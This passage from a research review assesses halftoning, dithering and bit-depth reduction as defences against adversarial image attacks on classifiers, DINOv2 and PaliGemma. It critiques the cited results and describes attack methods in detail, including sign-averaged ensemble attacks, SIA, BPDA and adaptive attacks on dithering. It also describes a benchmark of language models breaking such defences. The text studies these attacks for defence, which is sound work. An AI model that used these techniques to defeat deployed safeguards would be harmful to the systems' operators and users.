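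The weaker asymmetry for halftoning could mean that the halftone network is an easier target for transferred attacks than the 2-bit network, or a worse source of them. The second possibility fits how error diffusion works. A small change to the input can rearrange many dots, so BPDA may choose perturbations poorly even when attacking the halftone network itself.

Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, found a similar problem in networks whose weights and internal values were quantised. Attacks transferred very poorly between full-precision and quantised networks, and between networks with different numbers of bits. The quantisation gave little real protection, and quantising the internal values could cause severe gradient masking. Attacks made on a model with masked gradients are weak, so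 they transfer badly to any target. This could explain some low transfer rates from quantised sources, but not why attacks from a full-precision source fail on a quantised target.

Results for quantised networks do not generally apply to quantised images. In *Defensive Quantization*, rounding a network's internal values to between 1 and 5 bits reduced accuracy under a one-step attack from 39.3% to between 8.5% and 30.2%. Ravikumar and colleagues also tested quantised weights and internal values, but the effect on transfer varied so much between datasets and architectures that they made no general recommendation.

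An attacker who suspects that the target uses halftones could train their own halftone network as the source. The study's experiment on random starting weights suggests that this could work well, and that keeping the weights secret gives limited protection if the attacker can copy everything else. In the first version, Ravikumar and colleagues trained four full-precision ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their starting weights, and attacked one of them. Of the 1,000 adversarial images, between 509 and 566 also fooled each of the other three networks on CIFAR-10, and between 648 and 707 did on CIFAR-100.

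Two halftone networks may behave the same way, although BPDA could weaken the attack. A halftone target's low column average comes mostly from source networks that take other kinds of image, so it is weak evidence about an attacker who matches the defender's format. Guo and colleagues' rounding defence was also weaker once the attacker had the retrained network.

### Would the result change with another budget or quantiser?

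The grids that compare input formats under PGD use a budget of 8/255. Ravikumar and colleagues also measured how transfer changes with the budget for several pairs of networks, including full precision and 1-bit in both directions. They found that the curves cross, so they warn against generalising from a single budget. The number of transferred images closely followed

$$N_{st}(\epsilon)=a\,(1-e^{b\epsilon}),$$

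with $b$ negative, so that the curve rises quickly and then levels off at $a$.

Two such curves cross if one target's failure rate rises faster at first but levels off lower than the other's. For example, suppose the share of images that transfer is $0.5(1-e^{-\epsilon/2})$ for target A and $0.8(1-e^{-\epsilon/8})$ for target B, with $\epsilon$ in grey levels.

| Budget | Transfer to A | Transfer to B |
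|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 32% | 18% |
| 8/255 | 49% | 51% |
| 16/255 | 50% | 69% |

At 8/255, A and B look equally resistant, although B is clearly better at small budgets and A at large ones. The halftone, 1-bit and 2-bit networks could differ in the same way. The fitted curves can estimate the metric from only four measurements, but their predictions for CIFAR-10 are off by 0.055 on average, which is too large an error to distinguish three networks whose transfer rates are all low.

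The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed limit on perturbation size, so its results leave the question of budget open. It enlarges the perturbation until it reaches the required confidence, so attacking a source model that is hard to fool may take larger perturbations than attacking an easy one. Targets attacked from the same source are tested on the same images, so comparing targets is fairer than comparing sources.

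Setting the rounding levels from each batch's range could make a deployed system easier to attack. A large batch usually contains both pure black and pure white, so its range hardly changes. But suppose the system processes one photograph at a time and receives a photograph whose values run from 0.2 to 0.7. The 1-bit cut-off is 0.45. If the attacker raises the brightest value by 8/255, the cut-off for the whole picture rises by 4/255, and values just above 0.45 turn from light to dark without the attacker changing them. Fixed levels would remove this weakness.

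The halftoning follows the camera-sensor design and may not be Floyd–Steinberg. A different algorithm could leave a different amount of noise or sharpen the picture differently, and both affect how much of a perturbation survives. Any small difference between halftone and 2-bit targets might therefore not hold for the halftoning that later defences use.

Transfer also depends on architecture. On CIFAR-10, attacks made on VGG networks fooled ResNets more often than the reverse, and Ravikumar and colleagues advise defenders to avoid ResNets. Their main comparison of input formats uses ResNet-18 for both source and target, and they repeated it with VGG11 using single training runs. If the attacker's architecture differs from the defender's, transfer rates could be different, and the ranking of the three formats might change too.

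### Combining models with different inputs

If attacks transfer poorly between two networks, a defender can combine them in a voting ensemble. Warren He and colleagues had suggested in 2017 that ensembles are weak when attacks transfer easily among their members. Ravikumar and colleagues use this idea to choose members. They measure the metric in both directions for every pair, average the two values and pick networks with low averages. The ensemble gives the majority answer, or that of a randomly chosen member if there is no majority.

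To test these ensembles, they first strengthened the usual attack, which averages the members' gradients and moves each pixel value according to the sign of the average. One network with large gradients can dominate that average. Suppose the gradients for one pixel value are 0.9, −0.1 and −0.2. Their average is positive, so the attacker raises the value, even though that helps against only one of the three networks. The new attack averages the signs instead, so it lowers the value because two of the three signs are negative. This change multiplied the attack's success rate by up to 1.56 and required no extra computation.

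Three ensembles consistently did best in the comparison. One combined full-precision, 1-bit and 2-bit networks. The other two added a fourth network, which was either a halftone network or a full-precision network with a different architecture (VGG11) and optimiser. Halftoning was therefore useful in an ensemble but not essential, since two of the three best ensembles did not include it.

Sign averaging may also be less effective against four members than against three, because two positive and two negative signs cancel and leave the pixel value unchanged. If the four signs were independent, this would happen at three in eight pixel values. Some of the apparent benefit of a fourth member could come from these ties.

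At a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels, the three-member ensemble was 8.43 times as robust as the full-precision network, 1.30 times as robust as the 1-bit network and 1.36 times as robust as the 2-bit one. Most of the improvement over full precision came from using coarse inputs, and voting added about a third. The multiples also imply that the 1-bit network was about 5% more robust than the 2-bit one, but they don't measure the robustness of a single halftone network. The attacker used the gradients of every member, so this is a white-box result rather than a transfer result, and it depends on how well BPDA worked.

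Later work gives reason for caution about such ensembles. In 2025, Zhang, Lin and colleagues noted that transfer can seriously weaken an ensemble even when its members trained independently, and proposed transforming the members' training data to make their weaknesses differ. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) studies ensembles whose members each train on a different transformation of the same data. It suggests that adversarial images made on a single member may be enough to fool the ensemble if they transfer well to the rest. Ravikumar and colleagues found that the 2-bit network in their three-member ensemble resists attacks made on other networks, but that attacks made on it transfer well. An attacker might therefore do better by concentrating on that network than by averaging over all three.

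## Does dithering protect an already trained model better than plain rounding?

Ravikumar and colleagues retrained a network on coarse images, which is rarely possible with a large pretrained model. Belousov and colleagues therefore tested dithering without changing the models' weights. With three levels per colour channel, dithering scored clearly higher than rounding on three of four tasks and about the same on the fourth, but much of that lead was also present on clean images.

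### Six tasks and three attacks

The main model, DINOv2, converts a picture into features, which a small network called a head turns into an answer. PaliGemma connects a frozen image encoder, SigLIP, to a language model that writes text about the picture.

| Task | Model | Images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | DINOv2 | Pascal VOC | Accuracy |
| Segmentation (labelling every pixel) | DINOv2 | Pascal VOC | Overlap of predicted and true regions (mIoU) |
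| Depth estimation | DINOv2 | NYU-Depth | Root-mean-square error (lower is better) |
| Retrieval (finding matching pictures) | DINOv2 | Revisited Oxford | Mean average precision (mAP) |
| Captioning | PaliGemma | COCO | SPICE and RefCLIPScore |
| Answering questions about a picture | PaliGemma | VQAv2 | Accuracy |

All three attacks had a budget of 3/255 and took 50 steps of 0.24 grey levels. The first was ordinary PGD. The second, MI-FGSM, adds momentum: it keeps a running total $v$ of past gradients and follows the sign of that total instead of the latest gradient,

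$$v^{t+1}=\mu v^{t}+\frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_1},\qquad x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(v^{t+1})\big),$$

where $\mu$ sets how quickly old gradients fade. This steadies the direction of the attack and helps the perturbation transfer to other models.

The third, the Structure Invariant Attack (SIA), was designed to survive preprocessing. At each step it makes several copies of the image, divides each into blocks, and applies a random change to every block, such as resizing, flipping, rotating or adding noise. It then averages the gradients from all the copies. A perturbation that raises the loss on many altered copies is more likely to still work after a defender alters the image.

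For classification, segmentation and depth, the attacker increased the task error. For retrieval and PaliGemma, the attacker lowered the cosine similarity between the features of the attacked and clean images, which requires no correct answer. All of these attacks are oblivious, meaning they don't take the defence into account, so they test how well attacks on the undefended model transfer to the defended pipeline.

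Without a defence, DINOv2's classification accuracy fell from 94.89% to 0% under PGD and MI-FGSM and to 0.39% under SIA. SIA was the weakest attack on undefended segmentation and depth estimation, presumably because it sacrifices some effectiveness against the original model to transfer better. Better transfer made it more effective against defences. With JPEG compression, for example, accuracy was 52.69% under PGD but only 2.75% under SIA, so the SIA results deserve the most weight.

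### Dithering and rounding at three levels

| Task | Method | Clean | PGD | MI-FGSM | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Rounding | 85.85 | 80.08 | 77.72 | 65.66 |
| | Dithering | 91.74 | 87.81 | 85.19 | 75.23 |
| Segmentation | Rounding | 64.08 | 61.50 | 60.04 | 51.96 |
| | Dithering | 72.97 | 71.03 | 69.04 | 60.83 |
| Depth error | Rounding | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| | Dithering | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
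| Retrieval | Rounding | 77.65 | 76.03 | 74.61 | 70.4 |
| | Dithering | 77.12 | 75.29 | 76.31 | 72.0 |

Accuracy under SIA was 9.6 points higher with dithering than with rounding, but it was also 5.9 points higher on clean images. Retention, the score under attack divided by the same defended model's clean score, adjusts for that difference. It was 82.0% for dithering and 76.5% for rounding. With dithering's clean accuracy and its own retention, rounding would have scored about 70.2% under SIA, so roughly half of the 9.6 points comes from dithering's higher clean accuracy and half from losing fewer correct answers under attack.

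The reported accuracies are all consistent with a test set of 763 images. With that many images, dithering's 5.5-point advantage in retention is about two and a half standard errors, assuming the two sets of results are independent, so it is probably real. The images that a network still recognises after rounding are probably the easier ones, which should be harder to attack. This selection effect would raise the retention of rounding, so it can't explain why dithering retained more.

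The other tasks are weaker evidence that dithering is more robust. In segmentation, SIA lowered each method's score by 12.1 points, so dithering's lead stayed at 8.9 points. In depth estimation, dithering had the smaller error throughout, but SIA raised its error by 0.28, compared with 0.23 for rounding.

Retrieval is the fairest comparison because the two methods scored almost the same on clean images. Dithering scored 0.7 points lower than rounding under PGD, 1.7 higher under MI-FGSM and 1.6 higher under SIA. These differences may be too small to mean anything. Another defence in the study, two-level dithering followed by blur, scored about a point higher on attacked images than on clean ones, so retrieval scores evidently vary by that much for reasons unrelated to robustness.

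Belousov and colleagues also tested rounding at fewer settings than dithering. On DINOv2, they tried dithering with nine different numbers of levels, but rounding in colour with only two and three. Rounding to four or five levels would distort the picture less and might have closed part of the gap on clean images. These results therefore don't show how the best version of rounding compares with the best version of dithering.

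### From two levels to twenty

The number of levels affects how well dithering defends the model much more than it affects clean accuracy. The table gives DINOv2's classification accuracy with dithering, first alone and then followed by the optional Gaussian blur.

| Levels | Clean | PGD | SIA | Clean, with blur | SIA, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.52 | 29.23 | 27.79 | 89.25 | 80.21 |
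| 3 | 91.74 | 87.81 | 75.23 | 90.83 | 79.55 |
| 4 | 93.32 | 84.80 | 55.44 | 90.83 | 77.72 |
| 5 | 94.23 | 78.37 | 33.29 | 91.09 | 75.49 |
| 6 | 93.84 | 71.30 | 18.35 | 91.22 | 73.39 |
| 8 | 93.71 | 56.49 | 6.42 | 90.83 | 72.08 |
| 10 | 94.76 | 41.68 | 2.10 | 90.83 | 70.64 |
| 15 | 94.76 | 20.45 | 0.79 | 90.96 | 70.12 |
| 20 | 94.89 | 7.86 | 0.66 | 90.83 | 70.38 |
| No dithering | 94.89 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 90.83 | 69.72 |

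With two levels and no blur, plain rounding is a better choice for this model than dithering, because the dots make it misclassify even clean images. It labelled one clean photograph of a cat as a potted plant with 58.8% confidence. Dithering's retention of 101% is not a useful measure here, since the model gets hardly any dithered images right even before the attack. Rounding to two levels did much better and kept 54.65% accuracy under SIA. The gap was larger still in retrieval, where the clean score was 2.50 for dithering and 42.92 for rounding.

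Dithering to 20 levels does almost nothing to stop the attack. The perturbation budget is three grey levels and neighbouring output levels are 13.4 apart, but error diffusion preserves changes smaller than one step. In the six example pictures that Belousov and colleagues show, the wrong class kept nearly the same confidence at 20 levels as with no defence.

The change between these extremes is gradual and depends on the picture. At six levels, the model classified one attacked photograph of a person as "bottle" with 68.6% confidence, and gave "person" 28.3%. Without the defence, it had chosen "bottle" with full confidence. It classified another attacked photograph, of an aeroplane, correctly at nine levels and failed only at 20. At three levels, it classified all six photographs correctly, with at least 83% confidence.

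### Blur as a control

Dithering at three levels followed by blur did best overall, so we need to know how much of that result blur alone could have produced. Each cell below gives the clean score, then the score under SIA.

| Task | Blur alone | Three-level dithering, then blur | Three-level rounding, then blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 90.83 → 69.72 | 90.83 → 79.55 | 76.41 → 73.39 |
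| Segmentation | 71.16 → 57.53 | 72.12 → 64.58 | 52.23 → 50.99 |
| Depth error | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 0.85 → 0.88 |
| Retrieval | 82.08 → 75.08 | 77.14 → 71.66 | 66.00 → 64.4 |

Against the weaker attacks, blur provides nearly all the protection. Under PGD, blur alone kept 88.60% classification accuracy, and adding dithering raised this to 88.99%, a difference of three images. Under SIA, adding dithering raised accuracy by 9.8 points. The two defences had the same accuracy on clean images, so the gain can't come from dithering making the images easier to recognise. Segmentation and depth estimation also improved. This is the best evidence in the study that dithering itself helps against a transferred attack, although the comparison is with no quantisation rather than with rounding.

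In retrieval, the order is reversed, with blur alone scoring 3.4 points higher than dithering with blur under SIA and 4.9 points higher on clean images. Belousov and colleagues report that three-level dithering with a blur tuned for retrieval scores 85.7 on clean images and 77.3 under SIA, better than the blur-only scores in the table. The comparison is uneven because they don't report how blur alone would score with the same tuning.

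The strongest alternative was a diffusion model, which adds heavy noise to the picture and then removes it. It had 80.60% accuracy on clean images and 79.42% under SIA. Three-level dithering with blur got only one more attacked image right, which is effectively a tie, but it was ten percentage points more accurate on clean images and needs far less computation. That is a good practical argument for dithering when a small frozen classifier needs a filter that takes little computation, whatever the reason it works.

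Lo and Patel found blur less effective in their comparison of networks on CIFAR-10. Gaussian blur, JPEG compression and non-local means (a smoothing filter that averages similar patches) all reduced the attack's effect on the network's features too little to give much robustness. CIFAR-10 images are so small that a blur strong enough to remove the perturbation may also remove the object. Lo and Patel also allowed larger perturbations, up to 8/255.

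### PaliGemma

The results for PaliGemma are closer still. The table again gives the clean score followed by the score under SIA.

| Score | No defence | Blur alone | Three-level dithering | Three-level dithering, then blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, SPICE | 24.85 → 5.79 | 18.75 → 16.53 | 19.26 → 16.75 | 18.73 → 16.59 |
| Captions, RefCLIPScore | 83.50 → 55.62 | 77.56 → 75.56 | 76.94 → 74.00 | 78.00 → 76.00 |
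| Yes/no questions | 95.94 → 70.97 | 90.98 → 87.92 | 92.29 → 88.33 | 90.85 → 88.03 |
| Questions with a number as answer | 72.69 → 32.44 | 56.89 → 52.08 | 62.88 → 55.90 | 56.78 → 52.11 |
| Other questions | 77.12 → 32.70 | 66.88 → 61.48 | 69.22 → 62.15 | 66.88 → 61.67 |

(SPICE compares the objects and relations in a caption with those in human captions, and RefCLIPScore uses a separate model to judge how well the caption fits the picture and the human captions.)

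Adding dithering to blur changes every measure under SIA by less than half a point. Dithering alone beat blur alone by 3.8 points on questions about numbers under attack, but it was already 6.0 points ahead on clean images. Counting objects probably requires fine detail that blur removes and dithering partly preserves, so this lead looks like an advantage in image quality.

Two-level dithering harmed PaliGemma much less than the small DINOv2. With dithering and no blur, PaliGemma still answered 87.49% of yes/no questions correctly on clean images and 85.66% under SIA. Its image encoder is much larger, which may make it more tolerant of dots. Belousov and colleagues didn't test rounding on PaliGemma, so the claim that dithering beats rounding has no support outside DINOv2.

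(One row of the PaliGemma results also looks like a mistake. With four-level dithering and blur, accuracy on questions about numbers is 56.74% for clean images and 63.13% under MI-FGSM. An attack is unlikely to improve counting by six points when PGD and SIA both made it worse.)

### Larger versions of DINOv2

Belousov and colleagues repeated the retrieval test with two larger versions of DINOv2.

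| Retrieval score | Small (21 million parameters) | Base (86 million) | Large (300 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, clean | 84.46 | 88.17 | 88.91 |
| No defence, SIA | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.56 |
| Three-level dithering, clean | 77.12 | 85.23 | 88.58 |
| Three-level dithering, SIA | 72.03 | 82.76 | 88.85 |
| Three-level dithering and blur, SIA | 71.66 | 83.85 | 83.18 |
| Twenty-level dithering and blur, SIA | 74.80 | 82.00 | 79.60 |

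With the large model, three-level dithering barely reduced accuracy on clean images, and the attack then did no measurable damage. Adding blur made the result 5.7 points worse. Belousov and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that large models already tolerate the dots, so blurring mainly removes useful detail.

There are no reported results for blur alone on the larger models, but twenty-level dithering with blur is a reasonable substitute, since it scored within 0.3 points of blur alone on the small one. By that measure, three-level dithering without blur beat blurring by about nine points on the large model but lost by about three on the small one. Dithering's failure to beat blur in retrieval may therefore be specific to small models. Results for plain rounding are again missing. A large model might also cope better with rounded images, so the figures can't show that error diffusion is responsible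 for the gain.

### Does dithering disperse the perturbation?

Belousov and colleagues explain their results by saying that error diffusion "distributes adversarial perturbation energy across the image" so that blur can smooth it away, while rounding leaves more of the perturbation locally coherent. Their own measurements allow two checks of this explanation, and both count against it.

At three levels, blurring raised retention under SIA from 76.5% to 96.0% for rounding, but only from 82.0% to 87.6% for dithering. On all four tasks, rounding with blur lost less to the attack than dithering with blur. If dithering turned the perturbation into fine grain that blur removes, blurring should have helped dithering more. The results instead fit the error-diffusion identity, by which any smooth part of the perturbation survives dithering.

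This check has a weakness, because rounding with blur classified only 76.41% of the clean images correctly, and these may be the easiest ones. Dithering with blur might have protected them equally well, since it classified 79.55% of all images correctly even under attack. We would need results for individual images to know. Either way, the figures are no evidence that dithering makes a perturbation easier to smooth out.

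The sweep over levels is a clearer check. Accuracy under SIA without blur falls from 75.23% at three levels to 0.66% at 20, although the error diffusion uses the same weights and the same neighbours at both. Passing errors to neighbours is therefore not enough on its own to break up a perturbation. The difference is that the rounding errors are smaller at 20 levels, so the dots add weaker noise.

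Noise can also explain why dithering still helps after the blur, and why it helps less as the number of output levels increases. If the rounding errors are evenly spread over one step and unrelated from pixel to pixel, the noise left after this blur has a standard deviation of about 2.0 grey levels with two output levels, 1.0 with three and 0.1 with 20. A smooth perturbation of three grey levels keeps its full strength after the blur, while one with independent random signs shrinks to about 0.4. Real perturbations should lie between these extremes, so the remaining noise is comparable to the remaining perturbation at two or three output levels and much weaker at 20. Accuracy under SIA with dithering and blur follows the same pattern, falling from 80.21% at two levels to 70.38% at 20, close to the 69.72% for blur alone.

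On this reading, dithering masks the perturbation with noise but does not remove it. Noise should protect well against an attacker who did not account for it. Belousov and colleagues' separate test with an informed attacker offers evidence on whether it also protects against one who did.

### Halftones as an obfuscation

Attackers can also use halftoning. In *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023), Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, Google researchers who work on filtering harmful pictures, include it among 22 edits that fool classifiers but leave the picture recognisable to people. They apply the edits to ImageNet photographs and group the labels into 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and clock. The edits have no perturbation budget and don't depend on the model under attack.

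Unlike Floyd–Steinberg dithering, their halftoning divides each colour channel into blocks. It replaces each block with a circle or square whose size matches the block's average brightness, with zigzag lines, or with a matching number of random pixels. They also tuned the edits to do as much damage as possible to one large classifier while keeping at least 48 of 50 examples recognisable by eye. The results therefore apply to a particularly harmful kind of halftone.

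| Model, trained without these edits | Clean | Halftoned |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.9% | 13.4% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 97.0% | 55.8% |
| BiT-M ResNet-152x4 | 97.8% | 73.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L14 | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| ViT-B8 | 99.1% | 82.4% |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 98.8% | 84.6% |

Even the strongest models in this table lose at least 14 points of accuracy on a task with only 16 categories, without any adversarial perturbation. Larger models usually lose less. Among the CLIP models, accuracy on halftones ranged from 33.3% for the smallest ResNet to 73.8% for the largest transformer, consistent with the DINOv2 results.

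Dithering also lowered accuracy in *Learning to Structure an Image with Few Colors and Beyond* (Hou, Zheng and Gould, 2022), which reduced images to palettes of 2 to 64 colours and tested classifiers trained on the originals. In Belousov and colleagues' test, by contrast, dithering raised clean accuracy at three levels. The palettes may explain the difference. Hou and colleagues fitted each palette to the image, so an undithered picture already had roughly the right colours in most places, and dithering had less to correct than it does with fixed levels. An earlier version of the study, *Learning to Structure an Image with Few Colors* (2020), found that stronger classifiers did worse than weaker ones when very few colours were left.

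Training a model on edited images recovers most of the accuracy lost to the edits. When Stimberg and colleagues included 19 of the edits, halftoning among them, in the training data of a vision transformer, it classified over 90% of images correctly under each one. In their ResNet-50 experiments, mixing edited images into the training data did not reduce accuracy on clean images. A defender who can fine-tune a model on halftones may therefore not need the blur, but loses this defence's main advantage, that it leaves the model unchanged.

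## Does the protection survive an attacker who knows about it?

If dithering works by covering a perturbation with noise, an attacker who expects the noise may find a perturbation that works despite it. Other preprocessing defences have a poor record against such attackers. By 2018, adaptive attacks by Warren He, Athalye and their colleagues had defeated a version of feature squeezing, Guo's transformations and thermometer encoding. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) calls preprocessing defences "largely ineffective" against white-box attackers, citing Athalye's work and a 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues.

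Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoAdvExBench* that Athalye's paper broke eight defences, Tramèr's broke thirteen, and later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. Gradient masking is the most common reason for a wrong claim of robustness. They point out that researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so published attacks tend to target a weakness that many defences share. A little-known defence can therefore go for years without an outside test, so the lack of a published attack on it is weak evidence that it works. Their benchmark covers 46 defence papers, including papers on feature squeezing and thermometer encoding but none on halftoning.

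The benchmark asks language models to break these defences in four steps, which Carlini and colleagues take from the way human experts work:

1. Run the whole defended pipeline on an image and get the class probabilities.
2. Make the pipeline differentiable, or find a usable stand-in for the parts that are not.
3. Take a single FGSM step, to check that the gradient points in a useful direction.
4. Extend this to an attack with many steps.

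Most attempts failed at or before the third step. The best model, from early 2025, completed the first step for 31 of 51 implementations, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. When it could run a defence but not differentiate it, the cause was almost always a component with no obvious smooth version. In one case it wrote a gradient for such a component that just returned the sum of the input pixels, which was nonzero but useless for an attack. Halftoning has this kind of component, so an attack that fails against it may have failed at the second step, differentiating the defence.

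### Halftoning under white-box attack

Lo and Patel knew this history and thought halftoning was an exception. They argue that error diffusion keeps changing the values of pixels it has not yet reached, so an attacker can't easily work out how the halftone depends on the picture, and BPDA will estimate the gradient badly. In their conference slides, they conclude that the method is "robust against white-box attacks".

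Even if the argument is right, the obstacle affects only one kind of attack and doesn't reduce the number of adversarial images within the budget. An attacker can also calculate the dependence, because the algorithm is short and deterministic. They can run it and record each pixel's value after the incoming errors are added. If one of these values is 0.48, raising the pixel by slightly more than 0.02 turns it white, and running the algorithm again gives the exact effect on every later dot. If the rounding errors are evenly spread, about 6.3% of the values in a two-level halftone lie within 8/255 of the threshold, the same share as for 1-bit rounding of evenly spread values.

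They tested the argument on CIFAR-10, training a separate ResNet-18 on images processed by each defence. They used four white-box attacks, each with five steps. Two were PGD attacks, one with a max-norm budget of 8/255 and the other with a 2-norm budget of 1. The other two, which they had first designed for video, multiply pixel values by a factor instead of adding to them. With the factor limited to 1.08, a pixel at grey level 200 can rise by 16 levels, but one at 25 can rise by only 2. For JPEG compression, rounding and halftoning, the attacks used BPDA, with the identity function replacing the defence on the backward pass.

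| Training | Defence | Clean | PGD, max norm | PGD, 2-norm | Multiplicative, max norm | Multiplicative, 2-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 94.03 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| | JPEG | 90.06 | 2.97 | 4.82 | 1.81 | 0.22 |
| | 1-bit rounding | 78.87 | 15.26 | 10.84 | 10.79 | 4.52 |
| | Halftoning | 88.57 | 9.53 | 11.98 | 5.54 | 1.07 |
| Adversarial | None | 83.31 | 51.15 | 50.68 | 54.10 | 40.29 |
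| | JPEG | 24.97 | 38.99 | 43.72 | 59.15 | 44.72 |
| | 1-bit rounding | 71.66 | 47.34 | 42.40 | 48.50 | 41.63 |
| | Halftoning | 84.37 | 60.01 | 56.56 | 67.37 | 88.44 |

With standard training, halftoning gives little protection. Five steps of max-norm PGD, a weak attack by current standards, cut accuracy from 88.57% to 9.53%.

Rounding did better than halftoning against three of the four attacks, despite its much lower clean accuracy. Under max-norm PGD its retention was 19.3%, compared with 10.8% for halftoning. Under 2-norm PGD, the only attack where halftoning scored higher, retention was nearly equal (13.7% and 13.5%). The attacker used the same stand-in for both, so if error diffusion made gradients harder to estimate than rounding does, halftoning should have retained more. The opposite may have happened because halftones preserve small changes in local brightness, which makes the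 identity a better stand-in for halftoning than for rounding.

Lo and Patel describe halftoning each colour channel independently, and their rounding defence reduces each channel to 1 bit. This doesn't match Belousov and colleagues' claim that the earlier work on dithering was done entirely in greyscale, which would make these figures hard to compare with theirs.

### Does adversarial training make halftoning robust?

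Halftoning looks much better in the lower half of the table. Adversarial training attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. For a network with weights $\theta$ and a preprocessing step $T$, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(T(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the worst perturbation for the current network. Nobody can compute it exactly, so training approximates it with PGD or another attack, and the strength of that attack limits the result.

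Under max-norm PGD, halftoning reached 60.01% accuracy, compared with 51.15% for no preprocessing and 47.34% for rounding. Its lead over no preprocessing comes almost entirely from losing fewer correct answers under attack, since the two networks' clean accuracies differ by only one point. Its 12.7-point lead over rounding comes mostly from leaving the image more recognisable, which raises clean accuracy. Rounding kept 66.1% of its clean accuracy under attack, and would score 55.7% if it kept the same share of halftoning's clean accuracy. The difference in clean accuracy therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the lead, and halftoning's higher retention accounts for the remaining 4.3 points.

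There is good reason to doubt the figures for adversarial training, however, because Lo and Patel used the same attacks with the same settings for training and testing. This is a bigger problem than usual when the gradients are approximate. A network can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by changing so that the straight-through gradient points the wrong way, and both would do equally well on the test.

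The attacks also had too few steps to recover from early errors. With a max-norm budget of 8 grey levels and steps of 3, a pixel that moves in the wrong direction for three steps ends up 8 levels off. The two remaining steps only bring it back to 2 levels off, still on the wrong side of its starting value. The 2-norm attack is cruder, since its printed step size of 3 is three times the whole budget. Every step overshoots and the projection pulls it back, so the final perturbation mostly follows the last gradient, which is unreliable because BPDA gradients are noisy.

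In the JPEG row, accuracy after adversarial training is higher under max-norm PGD (38.99%) than on clean images (24.97%), which is a clear sign that something is wrong. Both figures are for training on the same attack, so they presumably come from the same network. An attacker can always submit the clean image unchanged, so a competent attack never raises accuracy. One explanation is that the attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, which may leave a trace of the label in the image. A network trained only on attacked images can learn to use that trace, especially if the attack is too weak to mislead it.

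Something similar may explain the 88.44% for halftoning under the 2-norm multiplicative attack. This is higher than the 84.37% on clean images, but the two figures don't contradict each other because they come from different networks. Each attack column reports a network trained on that attack, while the clean column reports the one trained on max-norm PGD. The 88.44% is still hard to believe. The same attack reduced accuracy to 1.07% with standard training, and adversarial training without preprocessing raised it to only 40.29%. If the attack worked properly, the halftone network trained on it would need a clean accuracy of at least 88.44%, almost the same as the 88.57% without adversarial training. Training on max-norm PGD lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points with halftoning and by 10.7 without preprocessing. Lo and Patel don't report the clean accuracy of the network trained on the multiplicative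 attack, so readers can't check whether the attack raised its accuracy.

The 60.01% figure looks less suspicious, but it comes from the same training method and an equally short attack. A longer attack could lower it substantially or leave it about the same. The result doesn't help someone who wants to protect a large frozen model, because adversarial training changes the weights.

### Belousov's informed attacker

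Belousov and colleagues tested their frozen DINOv2 model against an attacker who expects dithering. Each step of the attack dithers the current image to $K_{\text{attack}}$ levels with probability $p$, then computes the gradient as before, using the straight-through estimator for the dithering step. They tried five values of $K_{\text{attack}}$ (3, 6, 9, 12 and 15) and two of $p$ (0.5 and 1), and reported the most damaging of the ten combinations. The table gives classification accuracy.

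| Defence | SIA, oblivious | SIA, informed | MI-FGSM, oblivious | MI-FGSM, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur alone | 69.72 | 67.37 | 86.24 | 83.75 |
| 3 levels | 75.23 | 69.33 | 85.19 | 77.98 |
| 3 levels, then blur | 79.55 | 77.33 | 88.07 | 86.89 |
| 4 levels | 55.44 | 45.87 | 75.75 | 63.30 |
| 4 levels, then blur | 77.72 | 75.62 | 87.94 | 86.37 |
| 5 levels | 33.29 | 25.95 | 62.12 | 40.63 |
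| 8 levels | 6.42 | 4.85 | 24.90 | 6.68 |

With three levels and blur, the informed attack lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points (17 of 763 images). Belousov and colleagues conclude that the defence stays robust "even under worst-case conditions". The attack was more effective against dithering without blur. At three levels, dithering's lead over blur alone shrank from 5.5 points to 2.0 under SIA, and dithering fell 5.8 points behind under MI-FGSM.

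The informed SIA lowered the accuracy of the blur-only defence by 2.4 points, slightly more than it did for three levels with blur. The blur-only defence contains no dithering, so knowing about dithering should not help against it, and the gain against the blurred defences probably has another cause. SIA already alters its copies of the image at random, and occasional dithering adds one more alteration, which may make the perturbation transfer a little better.

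The results for different attack settings support the same conclusion. The table shows accuracy with three levels and blur, which is 90.83% on clean images and 79.55% under the oblivious attack.

| Dithering during the attack | 3 levels | 6 levels | 9 levels | 12 levels | 15 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At half the steps | 81.00 | 79.29 | 78.90 | 77.33 | 77.98 |
| At every step | 89.91 | 86.37 | 83.22 | 79.95 | 79.03 |

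An attacker who dithers at every step with the defender's own three levels comes closest to attacking the real pipeline. This was the weakest attack of all, and it cost the defence only seven images compared with clean accuracy. Ignoring the dithering altogether cost it 86. Accuracy fell almost steadily as the attack's dithering became finer or less frequent, that is, as the attacker took less account of the defence. Athalye and colleagues list a similar pattern among their signs of gradient masking, that an attack with less access does better than a white-box one. (Belousov and colleagues write that dithering at every step always left accuracy above the oblivious figure, but at 15 levels it was four images lower.)

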